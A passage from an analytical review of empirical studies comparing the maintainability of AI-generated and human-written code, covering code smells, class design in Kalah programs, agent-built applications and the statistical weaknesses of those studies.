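All three terms are subtracted, so less code always means a higher score. Halving the number of lines adds 6.6 points and halving the volume adds 2.1, for a total of 8.7. Removing one branch adds only 0.13. The AI functions in the benchmark scored 7 to 10 points above the human ones, which is about the gap their length alone would produce. Improta and colleagues draw the same conclusion and do not treat the higher scores as evidence about quality.

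Here is a function that might read a player's move in the one-class Kalah.

```java
int readMove(String input) {
    int house = Integer.parseInt(input);
    if (house < 1 || house > 6) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("Choose 1 to 6");
    }
    if (pits[house - 1] == 0) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("That house is empty");
    }
    return house - 1;
}
```

A shorter version could skip both checks.

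```java
int readMove(String input) {
    return Integer.parseInt(input) - 1;
}
```

The second version has three lines instead of ten, which raises its index by 11 points before counting the other two terms. It is easier to read, but it accepts a move from an empty house. Whoever fixes that later must first work out which rules the game needs and then write the missing lines. The index has no term for missing behavior, clear names, duplicated code or dependence on other classes.

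### Repetition

Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable each author's code is. They trained a simple statistical model on 90% of the code and measured how well it predicted each next token in the other 10%. The result is in bits per token, where lower means more predictable.

The results were mixed at first. GPT-3.5's Python was slightly less predictable than human Python, at 5.26 bits against 5.06. The researchers then replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder. With only the structure left, human Python was the least predictable, at about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. Human code was also the least predictable in Java and C. GPT-3.5's code had varied names but a fairly uniform structure.

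The human Python came from 12,632 repositories and so from thousands of programmers, while each model's code came from a single source. Code by one programmer, or by one team with shared conventions, might be just as predictable as a model's, and the study doesn't address this weakness in its comparison.

Uniform code isn't necessarily harder to maintain, because a programmer who has seen a pattern many times can read it quickly. Repetition here means that unrelated functions have a similar structure. Unlike copying the same lines into several places in one program, this doesn't force a programmer to make the same change more than once.

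### Earlier studies with conflicting results

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) had already reported in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* that AI code was shorter and simpler, based on 507,044 Python and Java functions. The 2026 benchmark reuses those functions and adds C, so the two publications present largely the same evidence.

Other research from the same period contradicts it. In *Comparing Human and LLM Generated Code*, Licorish, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) gave 72 Python tasks to GPT-4 and found its code more complex than the human solutions. Paul and colleagues ran three code checkers (PMD, Checkstyle and DesigniteJava) on solutions to 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow. The human solutions averaged 19.4 smells each, compared with 27.6 for Falcon-7B, 31.4 for Gemini Pro 1.0, 31.8 for GPT-3.5 and 35.8 for Codex. All four models date from 2021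 to 2023.

Two more studies had mixed results. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), Molison, Moraes and colleagues ran SonarQube on GPT-4o's answers to problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises and contest problems with human solutions. GPT-4o's code had more smells than the human solutions on easy problems and fewer on the hardest. *Can LLMs Generate Higher Quality Code Than Humans* (2025) examines 984 programs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the 164 small Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using three kinds of prompt. The figures here are for GPT-4 with the most detailed prompt and come from a summary by the software company Qt, *Are LLMs better than humans*. About 47% of GPT-4's working functions had fewer lines than the human ones, and about 34% had lower cyclomatic complexity. The rest include ties, which are common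 in functions this small, so the figures don't clearly favour either side. Qt also counts a lower Maintainability Index in 54% of cases in GPT-4's favour, although a lower index is supposed to be worse.

| | Language | Human code | Programs that fail tests | AI code, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | Python, Java, C | Open-source functions | Not checked | Half the length, fewer branches |
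| Molison and colleagues | Python | Answers from coding sites | Kept | More smells on easy problems, fewer on hard ones |
| *Can LLMs Generate Higher Quality Code Than Humans* | Python | Benchmark's own answers | Left out of Qt's figures | Mixed |
| Paul and colleagues | Java | Textbooks and Stack Overflow | Kept, then analysed separately | 42% to 85% more smells |

### Language and human baseline

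Differences in programming language explain little of the disagreement about complexity. Improta and colleagues found AI code to be shorter and simpler than human code in three very different languages, while Licorish and colleagues found it to be more complex in one of them.

Warnings varied more by language. In Python, 62% of Qwen's functions had at least one warning, the highest share, compared with 55% of human-written functions. In Java, Qwen had the lowest share, 27% compared with 34% for humans. Each language had its own code checker, so the difference could come from either the language or the checker's rules.

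The choice of human baseline explains more. Open-source functions often contain checks that are missing from their descriptions, and textbook answers are already tidy, so we would expect AI code to look simple next to open-source functions and cluttered next to textbook answers. The results mostly fit this expectation. Paul and colleagues also found ChatGPT's code more complex than the reference solutions in earlier work with the same collection of Java tasks.

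In the study by Molison and colleagues, the model and the tool stay the same while the human code changes. On introductory problems, GPT-4o's solutions had about 2.3 times as many smells as the human ones. The ratio was 1.2 on problems typical of job interviews and 0.8 on competition problems. The corresponding odds ratios were 3.57, 1.3 and 0.67, and only the first was statistically significant. People may write competition answers in a hurry and for nobody else to read, which would lower the standard GPT-4o is compared with. But the problems also get harder, and the study can't separate the two effects.

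Paul and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since their abstract describes a gap that grows with task difficulty, but their detailed results are weaker. Smells increased with complexity in both human and AI code, so the absolute gap also grew, but they found no clear link between complexity and the percentage gap. Even their hardest tasks were not very hard, as no reference solution had a cyclomatic complexity above 6.

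### Style warnings counted as smells

Paul and colleagues found that the AI programs had, on average, 12.3 more smells than the human ones, but 9.6 of those (78%) were indentation warnings, which have nothing to do with design. If a program uses a different indentation width from the one the checker expects, nearly every line can trigger a warning, even if the layout is consistent. An editor can fix all of these warnings with one command.

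Much of the rest is similar, consisting of missing comments, long lines, and unnamed numbers written directly into the code. The AI programs had 70% more smells in the study's "excessive complexity" category, but 99.6% of their smells in that category were lines with too many characters.

AI programs had 21% more design smells than the human solutions, but a single rule accounts for the whole difference. DesigniteJava reported an "unutilized abstraction", meaning a class that no other code uses, about once per AI program and never in the human solutions. Nearly all of these programs have only one class, so there is no other class that could use it. The difference may therefore come from how the researchers or the models packaged the code. Without this rule, the AI programs had slightly fewer design smells than the human ones.

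Cotroneo and colleagues found that a single Pylint warning made up 47% of all the problems in the human Python code. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal to a class, and Pylint gives this warning when outside code uses such a name. Some of the warnings may be false alarms that inflate the count for human code, because Pylint treats a method that has been cut out of its class as outside code.

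The underscore rule accounts for so many warnings that excluding it reverses the comparison between human and GPT-3.5 Python. Based on average function lengths, the human code had roughly 118 warnings per thousand lines and GPT-3.5's had 95. Without the rule, the figures are 62 and 92.

Severity labels don't solve the problem. SonarQube reported a "critical" smell in one human-written APPS solution because it began by importing everything from a library it never used, and deleting that line would fix the smell.

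### Programs that don't work

A program that does only part of its job can be short and tidy, so a study that includes failing programs may make AI-generated code look more maintainable than it is. Molison and colleagues saw signs of this in a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 240 of the problems and their solutions. Its code had by far the fewest smells, but only 7 of the 15 programs they ran passed. The ordinary version passed 8 of 15. A third version passed 13, but its prompt included human solutions to the same problem. These samples are small, so the pass rates are only rough.

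Paul and colleagues tested every program and reported the passing and failing ones separately. Falcon-7B had the fewest smells of the four models when all programs were counted, but 53% of its programs failed, and those averaged only 23.7 smells. Its working programs averaged 32.1, more than those of Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. For the other three models, failing programs had slightly more smells than working ones. Leaving out failures changes the ranking of the models, but every model's working programs still averaged at least 30 smells, compared with 19.4 for the reference solutions. *Beyond Passing Tests* also cites research by Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing programs.

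Incorrect functions could have a larger effect on the finding that AI functions are half as long. Improta and colleagues removed functions that their tools couldn't parse, but kept those that ran and did the wrong thing. In Qt's figures, which cover only correct functions, GPT-4's code was shorter than the human code less than half the time. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that incomplete functions caused the difference in length, but the unused parameters are also consistent with that explanation.

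Style warnings account for most of the extra smells in Paul and colleagues' results. The choice of human code for comparison and the lack of correctness checks probably account for much of the difference in length and branching. Language accounts for less than any of these factors.

### Almost no design to measure

None of these studies provides much evidence about how AI systems arrange a program. Only 68 of Paul and colleagues' 1,000 tasks needed more than one class. Bad inheritance or coupling wasn't possible in the other 932, so a low count of design smells there doesn't measure the author's skill. Improta and colleagues had to wrap each Java function in an empty class so that PMD could process it, then switch off 12 rules about classes to avoid warnings about the wrapper.

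The models sometimes made design decisions even though the prompt asked only for a function. Pylint flagged DeepSeek-Coder's code 64,279 times for Python classes with too few public methods. This suggests that the model tends to add unnecessary classes, but single-function tasks can't show whether it would divide a real program sensibly. A model could write short, tidy functions for all these tasks and still put an entire application into one class.

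## Whole projects written to the same brief: class count, coupling, cohesion and inheritance

The Kalah study by Zhang and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows how people and AI models divide a whole program into classes.

### How the study worked

The human programs were postgraduate students' answers to the first assignment in a course on maintainability. Of the submissions that passed all the tests, 93 were from 2021 and 57 from 2024. Zhang and colleagues generated the AI programs in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model's reasoning set to high or close to it.

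Every prompt contained the requirements, the tests and a request to follow Java's conventions for naming and formatting. One version contained nothing else. A second added broad advice, a single line asking for a clear object-oriented design. A third added specific advice, asking the model to build its classes around the concepts in the requirements, give each class one responsibility, keep methods short and classes small, store data with the code that uses it, and avoid unnecessary dependencies.

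The researchers ran each of the nine combinations of model and prompt 90 times. After up to five attempts at repair, 795 of the 810 runs had produced a passing program. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on its first attempt in 82 to 86 of the 90 runs with each prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 4 to 7, so nearly all of its designs had gone through repair.

For the comparison with students, Zhang and colleagues used only the AI programs written with specific advice. They thought this was fairest because the students were taking a course that taught similar principles. This choice also shows the models near their best, since they used fewer classes with less advice.

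### Lower totals, larger classes

The AI programs generally had fewer classes than the students' programs and lower total complexity, length and coupling. But the average AI class was often longer, more complex and more coupled than the average student class, and the largest AI class held a larger share of its program.

In the median program, the largest class contained 31% of the lines for the 2021 students, 40% for the 2024 students, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

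| Largest class's share of lines | Compared with 2021 students | Compared with 2024 students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.56 |

A delta of 0.87 means that a random Gemini 3.1 Pro program has a higher share than a random 2021 student program about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher share than the 2024 students only 54% of the time. So whether AI programs are more concentrated than human ones depends heavily on which students we compare them with.

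The measure's bias against programs with few classes doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.4's median program had six classes. Each would contain 17% of the lines if they were equally long, but the largest contained 43%.

These large classes were still small by professional standards. Multiplying the median length by the median share puts the largest class at roughly 100 lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 130 for GPT-5.4 and 80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same calculation for WMC gives about 31, 40 and 28, all below PMD's god-class threshold of 47.

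Cohesion was mostly worse in the AI programs, both on average and in each program's least cohesive class. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a single class often covers several parts of the game, so its methods work on different data.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with classes more cohesive than those of the 2021 students (delta of −0.42 for average LCOM and −0.75 for the worst class). The researchers read the programs and found that most of the classes had few fields, because the model kept much of the game's data in local variables. LCOM ignores local variables, so a class that keeps its data in them can get a perfect score. The researchers describe the code as procedural and don't count its cohesion as a strength.

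The AI programs also used less inheritance. The median inheritance depth of a program's deepest class was 1, the minimum possible, for every model and prompt. Houses and stores are the obvious place to use inheritance in Kalah, but the AI programs rarely had classes for either.

AI programs usually had a lower smell density than student programs, but the result depended on the model. With specific advice, GPT-5.4 had a median of 16 smells per thousand lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 207. Given the lengths of the programs, that is about 5, 12 and 33 smells per program. The first two models had lower densities than both groups of students, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage in class-level smells was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher density than both groups, entirely because of smells inside methods.

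### A single class with excellent scores

The table gives the medians for all nine sets of AI programs. LCOM is the average over a program's classes, and smell density is per thousand lines.

| Model and advice | Classes | Lines | Total WMC | Total CBO | Largest class's share of lines | LCOM | Smell density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 4 | 214 | 60 | 13 | 52% | 0.38 | 71 |
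| GPT-5.4, broad | 6 | 290 | 78 | 19 | 43% | 0.32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, specific | 6 | 301 | 81 | 19 | 43% | 0.31 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 4 | 205 | 57 | 12 | 50% | 0.25 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, broad | 5 | 227 | 62 | 14 | 42% | 0.27 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, specific | 5 | 245 | 66 | 15 | 41% | 0.28 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, none | 1 | 108 | 38 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 425 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, broad | 2 | 132 | 44 | 7 | 65% | 0.12 | 320 |
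| Gemini 3.1 Pro, specific | 4 | 159 | 46 | 12 | 52% | 0.16 | 207 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs written without advice are the shortest, have the lowest total complexity and coupling, and are perfectly cohesive. On those four measures alone, the one-class program would rank as the best design of the nine.

The total CBO of 4 comes from the program's only class, which must therefore depend on things outside the program's own design. This is the highest CBO per class of the nine, compared with about 3 for the others. The class has a WMC of 38, while the other two models average between 12 and 15 per class with any of the prompts.

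The smell density is also by far the worst, at 425 per thousand lines. A 108-line program has about 46 smells, nearly one for every two lines. Almost all of them are inside methods. One possible cause is unnamed numbers, which DesigniteJava, one of the study's two smell detectors, can report each time they appear. A program that refers to its pits by position would contain many of them. The class-level smell count is supposed to reveal bad arrangements of classes, but it showed almost no sign of a problem in these programs. It was zero for the same model's typical two-class program.

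### Houses and stores that exist only as numbers

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each program had classes for the six main concepts in the requirements: the board, the game, the players, the pits, the houses and the stores. They judged this by hand, mainly from class names, and accepted close synonyms. These are the shares of programs with a class for each concept. The AI programs are those written with specific advice.

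| | 2021 students | 2024 students | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 82% | 81% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Game | 68% | 63% | 99% | 96% | 33% |
| Player | 86% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Pit | 63% | 32% | 1% | 24% | 12% |
| House | 78% | 63% | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Store | 70% | 51% | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Median number of concepts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The models almost always wrote a `Board` class, and did so more often than the students. They differed from the students in the smaller parts, where most students wrote a class for houses but GPT-5.4 never did in 90 programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually left out `Game` as well.

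GPT-5.4's result is the hardest to explain by a shortage of classes. Its typical program had six classes, enough for all six concepts, but covered only three of them. The remaining classes presumably did other jobs, such as printing the board or applying the rules. Such classes can improve a design, but this measure counts only the six concepts.

The models may have failed to notice that houses and stores were important, but evidence from research on class diagrams, which show a program's planned classes and their relationships, is mixed. *From What to How* (2026) reports that language models reliably recognize classes in written requirements but are weaker at working out what the classes should do and how they should relate. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) finds that the models miss classes that human experts include, partly because experts use their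 knowledge of a field to add parts that the requirements don't mention.

A tendency to miss unstated concepts probably does not explain the difference between these findings, because Kalah's requirements mention houses and stores explicitly and every program in the study handled them correctly in the tests. It seems more likely that the models recognized the concepts but stored them as numbers in a list. A request for a working game, unlike a request for a class diagram, does not force a model to name classes.

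The specific advice called for classes based on the concepts in the requirements, so GPT-5.4's programs followed it only in part. The same prompt called for low complexity and few dependencies, and adding five extra classes can look like a poor way to achieve that.

When an AI program did have a class for a concept, it nearly always created the right number of objects from it. The researchers checked this by adding a counter to each class and running the tests. A program with a `House` class should create 12 houses per game, or 228 over the 19 games. Among programs with such a class, 84% of the 2021 student programs, 69% of the 2024 student programs and all of the Gemini programs created the right number. However, the Gemini result comes from only about 16 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student programs with the wrong number had also passed every test. A program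 might, for instance, create a new set of houses after each move, which is wasteful and confusing but doesn't change the result of the game.

### What design advice changed

More design advice led to more classes, and the largest class usually held a smaller share of the program. Total length, complexity and coupling also rose for all three models. Between no advice and specific advice, GPT-5.4's median total CBO rose from 13 to 19 and its total WMC from 60 to 81. The advice therefore made every model's design worse by these totals, although it spread the code more evenly across classes. Cohesion results were mixed, with average LCOM improving for GPT-5.4 and getting worse for both Gemini models.

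The amount of advice needed also differed among the three models. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of 13 design metrics changed significantly between prompts.

| | From none to broad | From broad to specific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 13 |

For GPT-5.4, one line asking for a clear object-oriented design produced nearly all of the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs kept changing with further instructions, going from one class to two and then to four, but even the four-class programs had half of their lines in one class.

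Smell density fell too. GPT-5.4's typical program went from about 15 smells to 5 while growing longer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from about 46 to 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 11 or 12. The slight fall in its density came from longer programs and was not significant.

The advice may have made GPT-5.4 less likely to write a correct program on its first attempt. It passed all the tests on the first attempt in 64 of 90 runs without advice, 48 with broad advice and 50 with specific advice. More classes give a model more places to make a mistake. Later attempts fixed all the programs that failed at first. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop.

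More advice also made the models cover more of the six concepts, but the gains were mostly in `Board`, `Game` and `Player`. For houses and stores, it helped the Gemini models a little and GPT-5.4 not at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general advice about good design may not be enough, and that a person who understands the problem should decide on the classes and their responsibilities, then let the model write the code. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, since they never prompted a model to write a `House` class.

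### The 2024 students

On many measures, the 2024 programs fall between the 2021 programs and the AI ones. They have fewer classes than the 2021 programs, use fewer of the six concepts and have a more dominant largest class. The obvious explanation is that many of the 2024 students used AI, but the study can't confirm it.

Smell density rose in 2024, mainly because of smells inside methods. Under the simplest version of this explanation, heavy AI use should have lowered it, because two of the three models had a lower smell density than the students. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students took AI code that didn't quite work and edited it by hand, which left the methods messier.

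A weaker group of students could produce similar results without AI, since less experienced programmers might write fewer classes and messier methods. But 98% of the 2024 programs had a `Player` class, up from 86%, and a weaker group would probably not improve there. The models also nearly always write a `Player` class. Neither AI use nor a weaker group explains all the results.

The researchers limited differences between the years by choosing two course offerings with the same assignment and lecturers. They acknowledge that student ability, teaching assistant support and teaching emphasis may still have changed. Because they kept only programs that passed every test, a change in which students passed could also have affected the results.

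The course's rules also provide little evidence about AI use. Tempero is a lecturer on a graduate course at Auckland that matches the study's description. The University of Auckland's *COMPSCI 701 : Creating Maintainable Software* (2024), the outline for the semester that included the 2024 deadline, requires students to submit their own work and acknowledge other sources, including those on the internet, but has no rule specific to AI tools. A student who asked a chat assistant to suggest a set of classes might not have considered that a breach.

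For these reasons, the 2021 students' programs are the cleaner human baseline. But the AI programs also look most different from these, and were written five years later. If teaching or fashions in Java design changed in that time, part of the difference has nothing to do with AI.

### Are the AI programs too simple?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the low totals as "oversimplification". They think the AI programs look simple because they leave out classes that a good design would have, so the remaining classes take on their work. They expect this to make the programs harder to understand and change.

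The researchers support this with five measures: fewer classes, less inheritance, fewer concepts, higher averages per class and a larger share in the biggest class. These measures are not independent, because they all depend largely on the number of classes. A program with few classes can't have classes for six concepts or much inheritance, and its average class will be large unless the program is very short. The best separate evidence is that GPT-5.4 left out houses despite having six classes, and that the researchers found a procedural style when they read Gemini 3.1 Pro's code.

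Kalah may also need only a few classes, because the game is small and a house is little more than a number of seeds. The `Board` below stores the pits as numbers but avoids the hard-coded 6s and 13s scattered through a careless one-class version.

```java
class Board {
    static final int HOUSES = 6;
    int[] pits = new int[2 * (HOUSES + 1)];

    int storeOf(int player) {
        return player * (HOUSES + 1) + HOUSES;
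    }
}
```

If the players are numbered 0 and 1, their stores are at positions 6 and 13. To play with seven houses a side, a programmer changes `HOUSES` from 6 to 7, and the list grows to 16 pits with the stores at 7 and 15. As long as the rest of the program uses `HOUSES` and `storeOf`, the change is as easy as it would be with separate classes. Yet this design would score zero for pits, houses and stores in the study's count of concepts.

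A different request would favour the students' design. Suppose a new rule closes a house for one turn after a capture. With a `House` class, a programmer can add a field that records whether the house is closed and check it in the method that removes the seeds. With a list of numbers, the programmer needs a second list for the closed houses and has to keep the two in sync. After a few more rules like this, the missing class becomes a real problem. Whether leaving it out was a mistake depends on which changes people ask for, and the study included no change requests.

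The researchers reply that weaknesses found even in a small project are unlikely to be confined to small projects. That is a reasonable guess about the models' habits, but leaving out classes does the least harm in a small project, so a model that writes Kalah with one class might still divide a larger program, such as a banking system, into many.

Some of the difference between the students' and the models' designs may come from the students having a better reason to plan for changes. The University of Auckland's undated *Course syllabus* describes a first assignment to develop "a tiny Java application" and later assignments that are likely to involve maintaining the same code. Students also had to submit a short report explaining their decisions. If the students in the study worked under similar terms, they stood to benefit from a flexible design and to earn extra marks for justifying it.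 The models' prompts called for good design in general but did not mention that anyone would modify the program.

An older experiment, *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style* (Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2004), tested whether dividing a small program among more classes makes it easier to change. Ninety-nine professional consultants, hired for a day, and 59 students each made a series of changes to one of two Java programs that control the same coffee machine. The centralized version put most of the decision logic in one class, while the delegated version spread it over many. Experts generally considered the delegated design better.

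Arisholm's lecture slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, list the classes in each version. The centralized version had seven, including a `FrontPanel` class that held the price, ingredients and preparation steps for every drink. The delegated version had 12, including a `Product` class for drinks and a `Recipe` class that controlled the dispensers. The difference resembles the one between a `Board` class that handles every pit and a program with separate classes for houses and stores.

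All participants first did the same test task so that the researchers could compare their skills. Each participant then made four changes, each building on their previous solution. The researchers had randomly assigned the designs within each level of experience, so a difference in results between the two designs is unlikely to come from one group having better programmers.

The senior consultants needed less time with the delegated design, but the junior consultants and undergraduates had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralized one. On average across all participants, the delegated design took longer to change and led to more defects. Arisholm explains the split by saying that novices try to follow a program step by step, which is harder when the steps are scattered over many classes, while experts can rely on what each class is for.

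So a design with fewer classes isn't necessarily oversimplified, and it can be easier for inexperienced maintainers to change. The result for experts supports Zhang and colleagues, although it comes from only 36 senior consultants, 17 with one design and 19 with the other. Both coffee machines were also carefully designed by people to illustrate a style. The centralized one still had separate classes for the cash box, the dispensers, the input and the output, so it is closer to GPT-5.4's six-class games than to a game that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote as a single class.

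## Larger generated applications: which design smells appear as programs grow

A Kalah program is only a few hundred lines long, so a missing class does little harm. For *AI-Generated Smells* (May 2026), Zhu and colleagues ran the detector PyExamine on short contest solutions and then on complete applications to see whether different smells appear as programs grow.

### Long methods in short programs

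The short programs were Python solutions to 90 programming contest problems. Five models each attempted every problem, first with a plain prompt and then with a more detailed one. The researchers randomly picked one verified human solution per problem for comparison.

| | Long methods, plain prompt | Long methods, detailed prompt | Temporary fields, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
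| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Human solutions | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A temporary field is a class variable that only some of the class's methods use. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people are careless about where they keep data but write short methods, while models store data properly but fail to break up long procedures.

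They also propose a trade-off in which more capable models write longer methods because they try to handle more special cases. The counts fit this only loosely. Llama 3.3 wrote no long methods despite its 70 billion parameters, and under the plain prompt the smaller Qwen model wrote more long methods than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems that no model solved, the larger models tended to write long, elaborate attempts, while the smaller ones tended to write short, inadequate ones. Part of the difference between models and people therefore comes from comparing failed attempts with working answers.

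The detailed prompt did not reduce the number of long methods, which the researchers take as a sign that prompting can't enforce good structure. But the prompt included an instruction to put the core logic in a single method called `solution`, which is close to an instruction to write a long method.

### Four smells in complete applications

Zhu and colleagues produced larger programs with MetaGPT, a system in which several AI agents take roles such as architect, engineer and tester. The agents used the model Qwen3-Coder 480B and wrote five Python applications: versions of the games Crossy Road and Pacman, a flashcard app, a personal finance tracker and the back end of an online bookstore.

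Each application had four prompts with progressively longer requirements, for a total of 20 programs. The shortest Crossy Road prompt included only the basic game. Later ones added rising difficulty, then a menu of levels, then coins for buying new skins. Every prompt also required object-oriented, modular code, because in early trials the agents had often produced a single script or one enormous class.

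With that instruction, the agents divided their programs into files, and four other patterns replaced long methods as the typical smells. The invented examples below show how each pattern could look in the Crossy Road game.

- **Overloaded manager classes.** A `GameManager` class moves the traffic, checks for collisions, counts the coins and draws the menu, so nearly every new feature requires a change to it. PyExamine's evidence for this is indirect. It reported too many branches and a high response for a class (RFC), but branches can be numerous without all being in one class.
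- **Repeated inline calls.** Five places in the code each load an image, scale it and set its transparent color, instead of calling one helper method that does all three. Changing how the game loads images then takes five edits.
- **Scattered functionality.** The player file holds the coin total, the menu file holds the prices, and the level file saves both. A programmer who wants to change how coins work has to find all three.
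- **Unstable dependencies.** A module that many others rely on itself relies on one that is likely to change.

A common measure of instability is the share of a module's connections that point outward. Suppose four modules use `rules`, and `rules` uses only `menu`. The instability of `rules` is 1/5, or 0.2. If `menu` uses four modules and only `rules` uses it, its instability is 4/5, or 0.8. A change in any module that `menu` uses may force a change in `menu`, then in `rules`, and then in everything that depends on `rules`.

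Zhu and colleagues call the combination of scattered functionality and unstable dependencies a "modular mirage", because the code is divided into files that do not correspond to separate jobs. They do not describe checking these warnings manually, although two of PyExamine's rules had given wrong results on the contest solutions.

Temporary fields, which no model had produced in the contest solutions, were among the eight most common smells in the applications. The contest solutions therefore probably lacked them more because the programs were small than because of any lasting difference between models and people.

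### Does more code mean worse architecture?

The study's boldest claim is a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", according to which an agent loses control of a program's architecture as it writes more code. The main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.94 between a program's length and its number of architectural smells, which are smells in the dependencies between larger parts of the program. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the programs by length and by number of smells gives the same order. The correlation was 0.59 for smells in the relationships between classes and 0.53 for smells inside functions.

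However, a longer program will usually have more smells even if its code is no worse. Here are two invented sets of programs.

| Lines | Set A: smells | Set A: per 1,000 lines | Set B: smells | Set B: per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 10 | 24 | 6 |

Both sets have a perfect rank correlation between lines and smells, but as the programs grow, smell density stays constant in Set A and halves in Set B. A correlation of 0.94 could therefore occur whether code gets worse, stays the same or improves with size. Zhu and colleagues recorded program length partly to calculate densities, but their published analysis uses only counts.

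Even a rising density would not be enough to establish the law. Architectural smells occur between modules, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of modules: 5 modules form 10 pairs, while 20 modules form 190. Programs written by people are subject to the same arithmetic. To show that agents in particular lose control, the study would need human-written applications of similar sizes, and it has none. (Class size causes a similar problem when researchers try to predict faults from class metrics.)

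The 20 programs also provide less evidence than 20 unrelated programs would, because they are four versions each of five applications. The number of architectural smells differed significantly between applications, so part of the correlation may arise because some applications are both longer and harder to organize. The study compares separate programs, since each prompt asked for a self-contained application. It doesn't follow any one program as it deteriorates, although the researchers describe their results as architectural "rot".

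### The null result for detailed requirements

Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in smells across the four levels of requirements, with p-values from 0.84 to 0.96. They conclude that more detailed prompts don't help.

Their Kruskal–Wallis test had little chance of finding an effect, because each level had only five programs, one per application, and the test ignored which programs were versions of the same application. Suppose the smell counts had been as follows.

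| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Application B | 200 | 180 | 162 | 146 |
| Application C | 400 | 360 | 324 | 292 |
| Application D | 600 | 540 | 486 | 437 |
| Application E | 800 | 720 | 648 | 583 |

If every application improved by 10% at each level, or 27% in total, the same test would still give a p-value of about 0.83, much like the real results, because the applications differ so much from one another. Friedman's test, which compares each application only with itself, would give about 0.002. The original test could therefore have missed a substantial and consistent benefit.

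The higher prompt levels added features such as coins and menus but kept essentially the same design instruction, so a larger experiment of the same kind still wouldn't show whether detailed design guidance helps. Extra features also tend to add code, and with it smells, which could cancel out any benefit from clearer requirements.

*The Code of Theseus* (2026) reports a larger test, with 340 valid runs in which an agent rebuilt 29 existing libraries. Giving the agent the requirements and a description of the architecture brought its module structure significantly closer to the original library's, with no significant change in how many tests it passed. Written guidance clearly affected how the agent arranged the code, though a structure closer to the original doesn't necessarily have fewer smells. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhu and colleagues for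 the stronger conclusion that detailed prompting did not prevent bloated and coupled code, without mentioning their sample size.

### Ten applications built with Cursor

In an April 2026 study, Kashif and colleagues guided the AI much more closely. In a pilot, short project descriptions had produced programs of under 1,000 lines, in which CodeScene found nothing significant. Larger programs built without a plan often failed to run or contained serious errors. For the main study, one researcher had Cursor draft requirements and a list of features, then build one feature at a time. The researcher tested each feature and asked for corrections but wrote no code by hand. Cursor selected the language model automatically, so the results can't be attributed to a particular model.

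The ten finished applications totaled 169,646 lines and averaged 114 files each. Two researchers checked each application by hand against its requirements and found the applications 91% functionally correct on average. Sixteen requirements were missing or did not work properly.

CodeScene's 1,305 issues come to about 7.7 per thousand lines, and SonarQube's remaining 3,193 come to about 18.8. The densities in this table are the study's issue counts divided by its line counts.

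| Application | Lines | CodeScene issues | Per 1,000 lines | SonarQube issues | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form plugin | 8,594 | 74 | 8.6 | 97 | 11.3 |
| Chart maker | 9,391 | 62 | 6.6 | 53 | 5.6 |
| Vocabulary app | 11,066 | 90 | 8.1 | 350 | 31.6 |
| Social app | 12,545 | 168 | 13.4 | 572 | 45.6 |
| Online shop | 14,644 | 113 | 7.7 | 268 | 18.3 |
| Blog | 15,071 | 116 | 7.7 | 584 | 38.7 |
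| Job applications | 15,312 | 75 | 4.9 | 253 | 16.5 |
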